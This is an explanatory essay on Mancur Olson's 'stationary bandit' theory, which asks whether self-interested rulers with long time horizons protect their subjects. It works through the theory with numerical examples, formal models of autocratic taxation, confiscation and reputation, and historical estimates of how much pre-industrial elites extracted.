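# The stationary bandit: do rulers with a long time horizon protect their subjects?

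## What is a stationary bandit, and why might he protect his subjects?

A stationary bandit is an armed ruler who monopolizes theft in one territory and takes it as regular taxation. The American economist Mancur Olson used the idea to explain how governments could arise without anyone agreeing to them, and why a purely selfish ruler might still benefit his subjects. A roving bandit, by contrast, is an armed robber who takes what he can from a place and moves on, with no stake in what it produces later. In the review *Economic theories of dictatorship*, Debs (2010) calls Olson's theory arguably the most important starting point for studying how dictators affect an economy.

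Olson (1993) opened *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* with a remark he had read as a student in Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a poor village in southern Italy. A monarchist in the village thought that a king looks after his country because he owns it: "Like the owner of a house, when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that the owner of a country would want it to be productive. He wrote that he had only recently found a way to reconcile the villager's point with the case for democracy.

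### Feng Yu-hsiang and White Wolf

Olson found part of the answer by chance, in a biography of the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang (Feng Yuxiang in the modern spelling). Warlords held much of China in the 1920s. They led armed bands, conquered territory, appointed themselves its lords, taxed the population heavily and pocketed much of the money. Feng was notable for turning his army against bandits, and Olson credits him with defeating the large band led by a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits. This puzzled Olson, because a roving bandit robs a village and leaves, while a warlord robs the same village year after year and has no better right to the money.

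The history doesn't fully match the parable. White Wolf (Bai Lang) had a few dozen men early in 1912 and more than 20,000 at his peak, when he ranged across five provinces. He died in August 1914, according to The China Project's *White Wolf* (2022). The Association for Asian Studies' *A Tale of Two Warlords* dates the start of the warlords' struggle for power to 1916, so Feng cannot have beaten White Wolf while ruling a domain in the 1920s. Not everyone feared him, either. A folk song praised him for robbing the rich and helping the poor, and he reportedly handed out stolen grain during famine. In Gansu, however, his men massacred Muslims, which turned the local people against him.

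Feng fits Olson's picture fairly well. His troops paid for what they requisitioned and rarely abused civilians. But the Association for Asian Studies compares him with another warlord, Zhang Zongchang, a former bandit who governed Shandong province from 1925 to 1928. Zhang's government printed money until it was nearly worthless, the province's schools had collapsed for lack of funds by 1927, and angry peasants formed a militia to fight his soldiers. Olson's theory could explain Zhang's conduct, since a ruler who expects his rivals to drive him out soon has little reason to spare anything. But Feng's hold on power was hardly safer. He lost a war in the middle of the decade and went abroad for a time. Feng was also a Methodist convert and a nationalist who drilled both creeds into his army, and those convictions may explain his soldiers' conduct as well as any calculation about future taxes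 does. The story illustrates Olson's puzzle, but it is weak evidence for his solution, which has to be judged on its reasoning and on better cases.

### The argument step by step

1. Uncoordinated theft destroys the incentive to produce. A single robber among many has so small a stake in a society's future income that he loses almost nothing by ruining it, and so he takes everything he finds. His victims lose their goods and also their reason to make any more. Anarchy therefore leaves very little to steal, which is bad for the robbers too.

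2. Large groups do not create order by voluntary agreement. Order is a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone in a territory at once, as courts and roads do. In a band of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers each family gets a noticeable share of the benefit of peace, and each can see whether the others are doing their part, so the band can keep the peace by consent. In a society of a million, someone who works to establish order bears the whole cost of his effort and receives about a millionth of the gain. Olson allowed that small tribes could sometimes federate. He maintained, though, that no one has ever found a large society that obtained order through an agreement among its members.

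3. A bandit who monopolizes theft gains by taking only a part. Once he is strong enough to keep other robbers out, whatever he leaves his subjects will still be there for him to tax. In his later book *Power and Prosperity* (2000), Olson gives the example of a ruler who cuts his take from 95 percent of output to 90 percent. His subjects now keep 10 percent instead of 5, so their reward for working has doubled, and output has to rise by only about 6 percent for the ruler to come out ahead. Olson's name for the ruler's position is an encompassing interest: a stake in a society's total income large enough that its holder gains from raising that income.

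4. The same stake gives him a reason to supply order and other public goods. Every subject is a source of tax, so he gains by forbidding murder and maiming. He gains from a road or a court whenever his share of the extra income exceeds what he spent on it. Subjects who need fear no other thief, and who know what the tax will be, can afford to save and invest, and their savings add to his later receipts.

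5. He does all this more fully the longer he expects to stay. A ruler's time horizon is how far ahead he counts gains and losses, given his patience and his chance of still ruling. Suppose that an olive press would bring him 10 coins a year in tax and that he could seize it and sell it for 60. If he expects to be gone in a year, he should seize it. If he expects to collect for twenty years and does not much mind waiting, he should leave it alone. A ruler with no reason to consider the future at all has the incentives of a roving bandit, whatever his title. Olson adds that war can shorten the horizon even of a king who is sure to go on ruling somewhere, because he may not know which provinces he will hold.

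Olson called the result "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image for self-interest that serves other people without meaning to. He objected to writers who describe such a state as a predator. A wolf preys on elk, whereas the stationary bandit is more like a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. (The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since ranchers do not keep cattle for the cattle's sake.)

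Olson's argument assumes that the ruler is purely self-interested. He admitted that this is a caricature of human motives, and he assumed it of democratic politicians as well, so as not to favour either system. The ruler has a reason for restraint only if he is both secure enough to collect tomorrow what he forgoes today and dependent on what his subjects produce.

### Forerunners

Few parts of Olson's theory were new. Thomas Hobbes had made the villager's argument in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*. He reasoned that no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight their enemies, and so in a monarchy the private interest is the same as the public. Hobbes also conceded, as a "great and inevitable inconvenience" of monarchy, that the king may strip any subject of all he owns to enrich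 a favourite. He replied that an assembly can do the same. Even if that is so, the concession matters for Olson's theory too, because an encompassing interest is an interest in the total. It gives a ruler a reason to want his subjects in general to prosper, but no particular subject can rely on it.

The point about taxes goes back further, to the fourteenth-century North African historian Ibn Khaldun. *Ibn Khaldun's Theory of Taxation and its Relevance Today* (Islahi, 2010) recounts his observation that a dynasty collects a large revenue from small assessments at its beginning and a small revenue from large assessments at its end. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote about the same limit on taxation during the First World War, in heavily taxed Austria-Hungary, and Olson credits both men. Gordon Tullock, a founder of the economic study of politics, had also treated government as a product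 of self-interested force in *The Social Dilemma* (1974).

Historians also made the comparison with organized crime. Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice, described governments as sellers of protection, whether or not people want it. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, illustrates Lane's model with a prince who can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds. If he collects 75 million in taxes, the remaining 25 million is his tribute. A self-interested monarch would set his spending on protection at the level that made his tribute largest. Citizens who owned the government themselves would try to keep both the cost of protection and the tribute low.

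Tilly is more pessimistic than Olson about how far a ruler's interest protects his subjects. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. Many governments meet this definition, he argued, because they provoke or invent foreign dangers and because their own repression and taxation are often the largest threat their citizens face. Olson compares the stationary bandit with anarchy, which makes a ruler who caused some of the danger himself look better than he should. Tilly also held that popular resistance in Europe forced rulers to concede protection and accept limits on their own action, whereas Olson's ruler provides protection because it is in his interest. If Tilly is right, some of the good conduct that Olson attributes to a ruler's interest was due to his subjects' ability to fight back, and a ruler who no longer feared them might treat them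 worse. Tilly offered this as a line of thought and said his essay contained no evidence worthy of the name, but his objection still applies to proposals to cure misrule by making rulers' tenure secure.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Olson argued that a settled ruler is better than anarchy and that a longer horizon makes a ruler better. He denied that a permanent ruler is good for his subjects, although someone who accepts the first two claims can easily move on to defending permanent one-man rule.

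Olson called the gains from even a minimal public order over anarchy colossal. He pointed out that most of humanity lived under autocrats (rulers whom no court, parliament or other body in the country can overrule) from soon after settled farming began until about the French Revolution, and that civilization advanced a great deal in that period. But anarchy is a very low standard of comparison. Even if people do better under a tax-collecting warlord than among marauding gangs, we can't tell from this how they would do under some other government. Olson remarked in a note that many of the most striking advances came from places without an autocrat, among them Athens, the Roman Republic and the Dutch Netherlands.

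Olson thought that subjects who cry "long live the king" have good reason to mean it, and more so if the king hopes to leave the throne to his child. His claim is that the same selfish ruler will treat people better if he expects to stay in power than if he does not. It does not follow that the rulers who last longest are the ones who treated people well. Debs points out that Olson treated a ruler's tenure as independent of the ruler's policies. In Debs's own models, a dictator may survive because he keeps the economy poor, for instance by moving his officials from post to post so that none of them can win credit for good management and become a rival.

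Olson called the villager's comparison of a permanent ruler to the owner of a house profoundly misleading. A landlord with one house has to compete with other landlords, but an autocrat in effect owns all the wealth in a country, including its people's capacity to work. With no competitor, he can charge a monopoly price on everything, and he gains by raising taxes until a further increase would reduce his revenue. McGuire and Olson (1996) proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* that a self-interested majority with earnings of its own would take less. There is also no natural limit to what an autocrat wants. Olson thought that autocrats' desire for military power, prestige and larger domains cost more than their palaces, and he gave the Soviet Union as his example.

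Olson had further reasons for doubt. Nobody can hold an autocrat to a promise to respect property, so his subjects never fully believe it. An autocrat also cannot allow an independent body the power to install his successor, because that body could remove him too. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected their subjects' property and contracts. He wrote that poor countries could grow very fast under a strong dictator with good policies, but only for the reigns of one or two dictators.

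Doubtful promises and disputed successions are reasons to think that no real autocrat has the long, trusted horizon that the theory assumes. Making a ruler truly permanent might remove both problems, but the objection about monopoly would remain. Even if a ruler could never lose power and his subjects trusted him completely, he would still set their taxes to suit himself and could still spend the surplus on armies.

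## How much would a secure ruler take, and how much would he provide?

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire modeled the stationary bandit mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Their ruler sets a tax rate, t, that is the same for everyone, and decides how much to spend on public goods, G. National income, Y, rises with G, since order and roads make people more productive, and falls as t rises, since people work and invest less when they keep less of what they earn. The ruler picks the t and G that maximize his surplus, tY − G.

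The model includes neither the passage of time nor rivals to the ruler. In a later version, in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) assumes that the ruler keeps his power indefinitely at no cost to himself and knows how his subjects will respond to a tax before he sets it. This ruler is about as secure as any defender of permanent rule could ask for, so a short time horizon can't explain whatever harm he still does.

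### The two conditions

When the ruler raises the tax rate, he takes a larger fraction of every income, but incomes shrink because people produce less. He keeps raising the rate until the two effects on his receipts cancel, which happens where Y + t × ∂Y/∂t = 0. Here Y is his subjects' total income, t is the tax rate, and ∂Y/∂t is the change in income per unit of change in the tax rate, with public spending held fixed, which is negative. He has no reason to stop short of this revenue-maximizing rate, because his subjects' income matters to him only as something to tax.

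The ruler pays the whole cost of a public good, such as a road, but collects only the fraction t of the income it generates. So he spends until the last coin brings back exactly one coin in tax, which happens where t × ∂Y/∂G = 1. At that point, the last coin spent raises national income by 1/t coins. In Olson's example, a ruler who collects a third of any increase in income stops spending when one more coin would still add almost three coins to national income, because he would get back slightly less than one.

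By the same reciprocal rule, any group with influence over policy stops enriching itself when the last coin it takes costs the nation the reciprocal of the group's share of national income. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's income-earning capacity. Such a lobby gains by pressing for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what they bring in. An autocrat who collects half of all income stops much sooner, when the last coin he takes costs society two.

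### A worked example

Suppose that national income, in millions of coins a year, is

Y = (1 − t) × 16 × √G.

Because of the factor (1 − t), output is proportional to the fraction that people keep. The square root means that each additional coin of public spending adds less output than the one before. If nobody supplies any order, G is zero and so is output.

With public spending at 4, a tax of 40 percent leaves output at 19.2 and collects 7.68. At 50 percent, output is 16 and the ruler collects 8. At 60 percent, output falls to 12.8 and he collects 7.68 again. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of one-half, whatever he spends in this example. It would peak at a lower rate if people responded more strongly to taxes. If output were proportional to (1 − t)², where t is the tax rate, the peak would be at one-third.

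At a tax rate of one-half, raising the ruler's spending, G, from 3 to 4 adds 2.14 to output and therefore 1.07 to his receipts, slightly more than the 1 it costs him. Raising it from 4 to 5 would add 1.89 to output but only 0.94 to his receipts, so he stops at 4. Output is then 16, of which he collects 8, spends 4 and keeps 4. His subjects keep the other 8.

A consensual government, by contrast, acts for everybody and so taxes only to pay for public goods. Its receipts must equal its spending, tY = G, so the people keep 256 × t × (1 − t)³. This is largest when t is one-quarter, which gives public spending of 9 and output of 36, of which the people keep 27. That is the welfare optimum, the tax rate and public spending that leave the people with the most income after tax. The consensual government spends more than twice as much on public goods as the ruler does, at half his tax rate, because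 it keeps none of the revenue and has a larger income to tax.

The ruler's order gives his subjects 8, and they would have nothing without it. They could have had 19 more if he had no monopoly, though he gains only 4 from it. Most of what they lose is never produced, because the tax is too high to make the work worthwhile and the public goods that would have made it more productive are missing.

The sizes of these gaps depend on the formula, but their direction holds more generally. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, Azfar and McGuire restate the model's conclusions that an autocrat always sets a higher tax rate than a consensual government and ordinarily spends less on public goods.

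Azfar and McGuire also ask whether elected local councils could make up the shortfall. Some reformers had proposed giving local power to minorities whom a central government exploits. Azfar and McGuire prove that a council which cared only about its own people would choose to do nothing. The ruler has already taxed the people up to the revenue peak, and any further tax discourages work so much that even useful spending can't make up for it. In the example, suppose a council adds a local tax of 5 percent to the ruler's 50 and spends it all on public goods. Total public spending rises from 4 to about 4.8, but output falls slightly and the people end up with 7.1 instead of 8. They would be better off with a tax cut, which the council has no power to give them. The proof assumes that the council can only tax and spend, so it doesn't cover a council that could refuse to collect the ruler's taxes.

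### When the rulers also earn a living

When national income falls, a ruler who lives entirely on taxes loses only tax revenue. Rulers who also have farms or businesses lose some of their own earnings as well, and McGuire and Olson extended the model to cover them. Let F be the share of the country's market income that members of the ruling group earn. The group receives the share S = F + (1 − F)t of national income, which is its own earnings plus the tax on everyone else's. Its members pay the tax too, but the money comes back to them. The group chooses t and G to make SY − G as large as possible, and it applies the reciprocal rule to S instead of t.

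In the example, this gives a tax rate of (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F). When F is zero, the rate is one-half, as before. A group that earns a quarter of market income sets a rate of one-third.

| Who governs | Tax rate | Public spending | Output | Surplus the rulers take from taxes | What people keep of their earnings, rulers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A ruler with no earnings of his own | 1/2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
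| A group that earns 1/4 of market income | 1/3 | 7.1 | 28.4 | 2.4 | 19.0 |
| A group that earns 1/3 or more | 1/4 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 27 |

Once F reaches one-third, the group wants a tax rate of only one-quarter, just enough to pay for the public goods it wants. A higher tax would cost its members more in lost earnings than they would receive from it. When F is one-third or more, the group behaves exactly as the consensual government does. McGuire and Olson call such a group a super-encompassing interest, meaning a ruling group that earns so much of the society's market income that it gains nothing by taxing others for its own benefit. Even without any goodwill towards people who have no voice, it treats them as well as it treats its own members.

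Below the threshold, rulers can impose large losses on the rest of the population for a small gain to themselves. The group that earns a quarter of market income ends up with 7.1 in earnings and surplus combined, compared with 6.75 if it had governed for everybody. Its gain of less than 0.4 comes with a loss of 6 for the rest of the population.

The super-encompassing result is the most hopeful one in the model, but F measures income rather than the number of people, so a rich oligarchy could pass the threshold while a poor majority fell short. The result also depends on the rulers paying the same tax rate as everyone else, as McGuire makes explicit. Ruling groups have often paid less. Under the Roman Empire, Italy paid no direct tax on land while the provinces did. In the numerical example, a ruling group that exempted itself would have no reason to spare anyone else and would tax them at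 one-half, however much it earned.

### When a ruler can tax without discouraging work

The ruler in the example leaves his subjects half of their output because they would produce too little if he took more. Suppose he finds a tax that does not discourage production, such as a lump-sum tax, which is a fixed sum that each person owes regardless of earnings. Working an extra hour no longer raises a person's tax, so output is 16 × √G.

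The ruler now has much more reason to invest, because he can collect the whole of any increase in output. He spends on public goods until the last coin adds one coin to national income, which raises G from 4 to 64. Output is 128, eight times what it was under the ordinary tax, and 64 is left after the cost of the public goods. A planner who cared only about the people would spend the same amount. But the ruler can take everything above what his subjects need to live. If they need 8, he keeps 56, and they are as well off as they were under the ordinary tax. If they can survive on 5, they are worse off than before, despite the higher output.

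So a better method of extraction makes the country richer and its investment more efficient, but the subjects may gain nothing. In this case, a ruler's interest in output does not imply an interest in his people's standard of living. The two went together under the income tax only because he had to leave people a share to keep them working.

McGuire defines the subjects' minimum somewhat differently, as the lowest standard of living at which the ruler can stay in power. By this definition, subjects may keep more than they need to survive, but only because they could otherwise bring him down. A ruler whom nobody could remove would not have this reason to leave them more than subsistence.

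McGuire also found that a selfish ruler may provide more public goods than a benevolent one. A lump-sum tax makes people poorer, so they usually work longer hours, and the more they work, the more a road or a harbour adds to output. The same can happen under an ordinary income tax if people respond to lower take-home pay by working more. Olson later used a related idea to explain how the Soviet Union under Stalin invested so much. Heavy public investment is therefore poor evidence that a ruler's interests match his subjects'.

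In the late 1970s, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan had used similar reasoning to ask what taxing powers citizens should grant a government in a constitution. They assumed that a government, left to itself, will collect as much revenue as it can. They concluded that citizens are safer if the constitution limits tax rates and what the government may tax, even if this makes taxation less efficient. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice in public finance, which is to prefer broad taxes that people can't easily avoid, since these do the least damage for each coin they raise.

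The worked example supports them. Suppose a law caps the ruler's income tax at one-quarter. His stake in national income is smaller, so he cuts public spending from 4 to 2.25. The lower tax more than makes up for this, and output rises to 18. His subjects keep 13.5 instead of 8, so the cap helps them even though it weakens the ruler's encompassing interest. They would keep 27 under a consensual government, which charges the same rate and spends all the proceeds on them. However, nobody can impose such a law on an autocrat.

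### How much did rulers take?

Olson believed that the largest autocracies in Western history taxed as the model predicts. He wrote that the Bourbon kings of France, especially just before the Revolution, and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually raised its tax rates to the revenue peak or beyond. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the revenue peak of a past economy. Historians can estimate a related quantity, the share of a society's spare income that went to the people at the top.

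The most useful measure is the extraction ratio, from *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson 2011). It is a society's actual Gini coefficient as a percentage of the highest one it could sustain. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all incomes are equal to 100 when one person has everything. A poor society can't be very unequal for long, since most of its people must receive enough to live on. Milanovic and his colleagues imagine 100 people who each need 10 units to survive and who together produce 1,050. If 99 of them get the bare minimum, the hundredth can have only 60, so the highest sustainable coefficient is 4.7. If total income grows to 2,000, the person at the top can take 1,010, and the highest sustainable coefficient rises to 49.5.

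Milanovic and colleagues calculated the ratio for 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. The average was 76.8 percent, and the lowest was 48 percent, for Java in 1924. Mughal India in 1750 and New Spain (colonial Mexico and its surroundings) around 1790 were above 100 percent, which no society can sustain. Measurement error may explain this, but they point out that both places were notoriously exploitative and that some people there may have lived below subsistence for a time. For the modern countries on the same territories, the average is 44 percent.

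These numbers fit the idea that people with power take most of what there is to take, but they fit the stationary bandit theory less well. The ratio counts the incomes of landlords and merchants as well as the ruler's, and it doesn't clearly separate autocracies from other governments. It was 76 percent in France under the absolute monarchy in 1788, and about 72 percent in Holland, part of a republic, in 1732. The ratio has fallen since then partly because countries have grown richer. Growth raises the highest possible inequality, which lowers the ratio even if nobody at the top takes a smaller share.

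Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel separate the ruler's taxes from the income of the elite in *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*. They estimate extraction ratios of 69 percent for Rome around AD 165, 80 percent for Han China around AD 2 and 89 percent for the Aztec Empire around 1492. Yet the Roman state collected only about 5 to 7 percent of the empire's total product in tax, and the main Han taxes took about 10 percent of an average farming household's yield. The emperors' own incomes were vast for individuals but came to less than 1 percent of all income in either empire. The richest 1 percent received 19 percent of all income in Rome and 26 percent in Han China.

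The ruler's tax was thus a small part of what ordinary people gave up. An early empire may have been unable to collect more, in which case 6 percent could have been close to its revenue peak. The emperor may also have left the surplus to people whose help he needed. Rome brought provincial elites into its administration and relied on them to govern. Either way, a peasant near subsistence had little reason to care whether his grain went to a tax collector or to a landlord the emperor protected. Olson's model has one thief in each territory. If the thief has many partners with their own ways of taking a share, we can learn little from his low tax rate about how much his subjects keep.

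All of these estimates are rough, because they rest on tables of the number of people in each social class and their average income, which scholars have had to piece together from incomplete records. Alfani and his colleagues say that their figures show orders of magnitude. That is enough to rule out the idea that rulers with an interest in a prosperous country left most of the surplus with the people who produced it.

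### Why do democracies collect more tax?

The model predicts that a majority with earnings of its own will tax less than an autocrat would, but modern democracies tax a great deal. In *An Olsonian puzzle*, Dourado compared 162 countries and found that the more democratic ones have larger public sectors. He estimated that in a country of average wealth, a completely autocratic government would spend about 24.5 percent of national income and a completely democratic one about 37.5 percent. The relationship still held when he measured taxes instead of spending and when he controlled for income per person. He concluded that Olson's theory doesn't seem to be true.

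One reply is that governments use the money differently. The model's autocrat taxes heavily to keep a surplus for himself, whereas a democracy returns much of its revenue to the population as schools, health care and pensions. In the worked example, the ruler and the consensual government each spend a quarter of national income on public goods, so they look the same if the ruler's private surplus is hidden. This partly weakens Dourado's comparison, since a dictator's surplus may never appear in his published accounts, but it doesn't explain why democracies spend 13 percentage points more. Explaining that requires factors the simple model leaves out, such as transfers between groups of citizens. Olson expected such transfers, and warned against concluding that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships, because small parties and lobbies with narrow interests can push redistribution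 very far.

A second reply is that autocrats take much of what they want without calling it tax. Olson wrote of a ruler's "taxes and other exactions". Han China, for example, relied heavily on conscripted labour for its public works, and at least six times it forced wealthy families from subject regions to move to the region around the capital. Zhang Zongchang, the warlord who ruined Shandong's currency, took goods from everyone who had to accept his paper money. A person who must work on a canal for a month without wages has paid a tax of a month's income, though it appears in no budget. But this reply resolves the puzzle only if such exactions are very large in today's autocracies, and larger there than in democracies by at least the 13 points. That may be true in some of them, but neither Olson's essay nor Dourado's comparison has the figures to show it for autocracies in general.

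The most promising reply is that a dictator may collect less than a democracy even when he takes as much as he can, because he can tax only the income he can find. Suppose a dictator's officials can trace 40 percent of national income and he taxes it at 50 percent. He collects 20 percent of national income and can get no more. A democracy whose officials can trace 90 percent and which taxes it at 40 percent collects 36 percent, and it could still collect more.

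Democracies might have more of this capacity because of how they spend the money. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) mathematically models a ruling elite whose subjects can understate their incomes at some cost to themselves. The elite sets the revenue-maximizing tax rate, as Olson's ruler does. It can raise more when income is harder to hide, and the most it can raise also depends on how much of the revenue it spends on public goods. An elite that cares too little about public goods will still keep the revenue for itself, however scrupulous its taxpayers are. If this is right, some dictators have low revenues because they won't spend them on anything their subjects want.

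This reply saves the theory, but if any tax take, however low, could be a dictator's maximum, then comparing tax rates across countries can neither confirm nor refute it. A fair test would hold the country and its tax officials constant and change only who rules. Dourado's figures do refute the simpler claim that one can recognize an autocracy by its high taxes. The model also excludes from the start another explanation for low taxes under dictators, which is that a dictator may stop short of the revenue peak because he is afraid of losing his subjects' support to a rival. In that case, he would tax more if he were secure.

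## Does a long future keep a ruler from confiscating?

A ruler who wants more than taxes will bring him can take the property itself, like the olive press in the earlier example. Olson argued that, in general, a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he is in power. The same reasoning applies when he refuses to repay a loan or prints money to spend. Olson thought monarchs and dictators had done such things almost too many times to count.

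### How long is long enough?

Suppose that a mill yields 10 coins a year and that the ruler could seize it and sell it abroad for 100. If he leaves it with its owner and taxes the yield at one-half, he collects 5 a year. Let d be the weight he gives to a coin next year compared with a coin this year. Starting with this year's tax, the mill in its owner's hands is worth

5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5/(1 − d)

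to him. This reaches 100 when d is 0.95, so leaving the mill alone pays only if he gives next year at least 95 percent of this year's weight. For a ruler who cares only about whether he will still be in power, d is his chance of surviving the year. A 95 percent chance each year means about twenty years of expected rule. If he is also impatient, he needs longer. A ruler who expects to last 33 years, but who also values next year's coin at 3 percent less than this year's, has a d of about 0.94 and seizes the mill.

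A lower tax makes seizure more tempting because the ruler gives up less future revenue by taking everything now. At a tax of one-quarter, he collects 2.5 a year and must expect to rule for forty years before he prefers the tax to the sale.

He may also keep the mill and run it himself. If he is a poor manager and gets only 60 percent of what the owner got, he has 6 coins a year instead of 5 in tax, so he gains a coin every year he rules. No time horizon protects this owner, and a longer one makes the theft more profitable. In general, the ruler gains by taking over any business if the percentage of the owner's income that he could earn from it is higher than the tax rate.

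Only the prospect of losing other people's investment can deter the ruler from seizing a mill. If the seizure frightens one person out of building a similar mill, the ruler loses 5 coins a year in tax to gain 1. He still comes out ahead if he can seize more than five mills for every one that people decide not to build. A far-sighted ruler has more reason to worry about discouraging investment, because the lost taxes lie in the future. But an owner's safety depends on how many other people take his loss as a warning. They may not see it as one if the owner belongs to an unpopular minority, or if he quarrelled with the ruler in a way they can easily avoid.

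### A promise that nobody can enforce

Before anyone builds a mill, the ruler has good reason to reassure investors by promising to leave their property alone. Once the mill is built, the owner has already spent his money, and the ruler can always get more today by taking more. The owner can foresee this, so he builds a smaller mill or none. This is the commitment problem, a ruler's inability to make a believable promise when nobody can hold him to it. It harms the ruler too, because he would be richer if he could bind himself to keep the promise.

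Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asked why rulers and subjects don't strike a bargain. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make enforceable contracts at no cost will agree on whatever arrangement produces the most, no matter who holds the rights at the start. If this were true of politics, a dictator would let his country prosper and take a share of the gains. Acemoglu's answer is that the state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce one against the people who control the state. Paying the ruler to leave doesn't work either, because once he has given up power in return for a pension, he can't make the citizens keep paying it.

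Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory in *The Political Coase Theorem* and found that groups did better when players had more ways to commit themselves. This supports the logic, although laboratory players have far less at stake than a dictator.

Olson's historical evidence was that he knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had always respected property. He thought investors acted on this risk, since capital often flees dictatorships for stable democracies that offer only modest returns. But by Olson's historical standard, one confiscation by one king disqualifies a whole dynasty. Even if each ruler had an 80 percent chance of respecting property throughout his reign, a line of ten would all do so only about one time in nine. The absence of such dynasties is therefore good evidence that property is unsafe over several successions, but weaker evidence about what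 a single ruler would do if he never had to hand over power.

### When a reputation can replace a binding promise

A ruler who cannot bind himself may still keep his word to preserve his reputation. In *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, Grossman and Noh (1988) worked out how far this can protect his subjects. In their model, people divide their time between producing goods the ruler can tax and doing other work he can't tax. The ruler announces a tax rate in advance. When the goods are ready, he can keep to that rate or take everything. If he takes everything, people expect him to do it again, so they stop producing anything he can tax.

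Suppose a ruler has announced a tax rate x on yearly output worth Y, and his chance of surviving each year is p. If he keeps his word, he collects xY this year and in every later year that he survives, for an expected total of xY/(1 − p). If he takes everything, he gets Y once and nothing afterwards. He therefore keeps his word only if x is at least 1 − p.

A ruler with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year can credibly promise any tax of 10 percent or more. If his chance is only 40 percent, nobody will believe a promise to tax at less than 60 percent, because a lower tax would bring him too little future income to keep him from confiscating. Such a ruler can end up with a tax so high that he would collect more at a lower rate, if people believed he would stick to it.

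So far, this supports Olson, since a more secure ruler can make more credible promises. But a ruler who can credibly promise a low tax may not want to charge one. Grossman and Noh show that, if his survival doesn't depend on how his subjects fare, he promises and charges the revenue-maximizing rate. He charges less only if mistreating his subjects makes him more likely to lose power to a rival. In that case, he gives up some revenue this year for a better chance of collecting next year.

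The table applies their formulas to a case in which revenue peaks at a tax rate of one-half. The middle column shows how much the ruler's chance of staying in power through the year falls if he makes each subject worse off by a tenth of what that person would produce for the market without any tax.

| Chance of surviving each year | Fall in that chance if he harms his subjects | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|
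| 40 percent | any | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | none | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | about 1 point | 43 percent |
| 90 percent | 4.5 points | 19 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 points or more | 10 percent |
| 99 percent | none | 50 percent |

In this example, a ruler without competitors sets the tax at 60 percent when his chance of surviving the year is 40 percent. Once that chance reaches one-half, he lowers the tax to the revenue peak of 50 percent. Raising his chance of survival further, to 90 or even 99 percent, does nothing more for his subjects unless he also has to compete for their support.

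When the ruler's chance of survival is 90 percent, no amount of competition can push the tax below 10 percent, because people wouldn't believe a promise to tax less than that. Grossman and Noh conclude that subjects do best when a political system is both stable and competitive, and they use this to explain the relatively benevolent policies of some modern democracies. They add that the competitors must be real outsiders, because factions that take turns in office and share the proceeds give the ruler no reason to tax less.

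Two features of the model make reputation look more effective than it probably is. First, the ruler can seize only one year's output, whereas the mill in the earlier example sells for ten years' worth. At a tax of one-half, a ruler needs a 95 percent chance of surviving each year to have reason to leave the mill alone, compared with 50 percent when only one year's output is at stake. Second, the model assumes that everyone learns of a broken promise and permanently stops producing taxable goods. A ruler who robs a few people quietly, or who can persuade the rest that the victims deserved it, will lose much less tax revenue.

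Grossman and Noh also take the stability of the system and the strength of the competition as given, and they note that they leave out the use of police powers to suppress dissent. A real ruler who jails his rivals makes himself more secure and makes his survival depend less on what his subjects think of him. His time horizon becomes longer, but he might move from the row of the table with a 19 percent tax to the last row, where the tax is 50 percent, because he no longer has a reason to please anyone.

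### Patient rulers whom citizens can dismiss

Patience matters more in other formal models. In *Political Economy of Mechanisms* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2008), citizens work each year, and a selfish politician then divides the output between their consumption, his own, and investment for the following year. The citizens then choose whether to keep him. He could take the whole output at any time, so they have to allow him enough future income to make restraint worthwhile.

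The more the citizens produce, the more a politician can gain by confiscating it, so at some stage they do best by producing less than they otherwise would. This has an effect similar to a tax on work. In the simplest version, without capital, it happens at the start and fades later if the politician is at least as patient as the citizens. A reward promised for the tenth year gives him a reason not to confiscate in that year or in any of the nine before it. The citizens therefore do best to delay his rewards, and eventually he expects enough future reward that the temptation to confiscate no longer limits what they produce. If he is less patient than the citizens, the losses never disappear. In Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski's *Political Economy of Ramsey Taxation*, whether taxes on capital fall to zero in the long run depends on the same condition.

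In the arrangement that is best for the citizens, the first politician stays in office forever, but only because he keeps to the arrangement. If he took more than his agreed share, the citizens would replace him at once and he would get nothing more. The result therefore doesn't prove that permanent rule is good for people. Without the power to replace him, the citizens could punish him only by working less, which would also hurt them. Nor does the politician become less greedy. He still collects his income, and only the waste involved in providing it disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the best outcome that citizens could reach, which is not necessarily the one they would get. If the citizens can't make his rewards rise over time, and instead hold him to the same terms every year, the waste never goes away.

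In Acemoglu's earlier model, subjects can trust a sufficiently patient ruler enough to invest the efficient amount, even though he holds all the power. But if he also has all the bargaining power, he takes the whole gain and leaves them no better off than if they had produced only what he couldn't tax.

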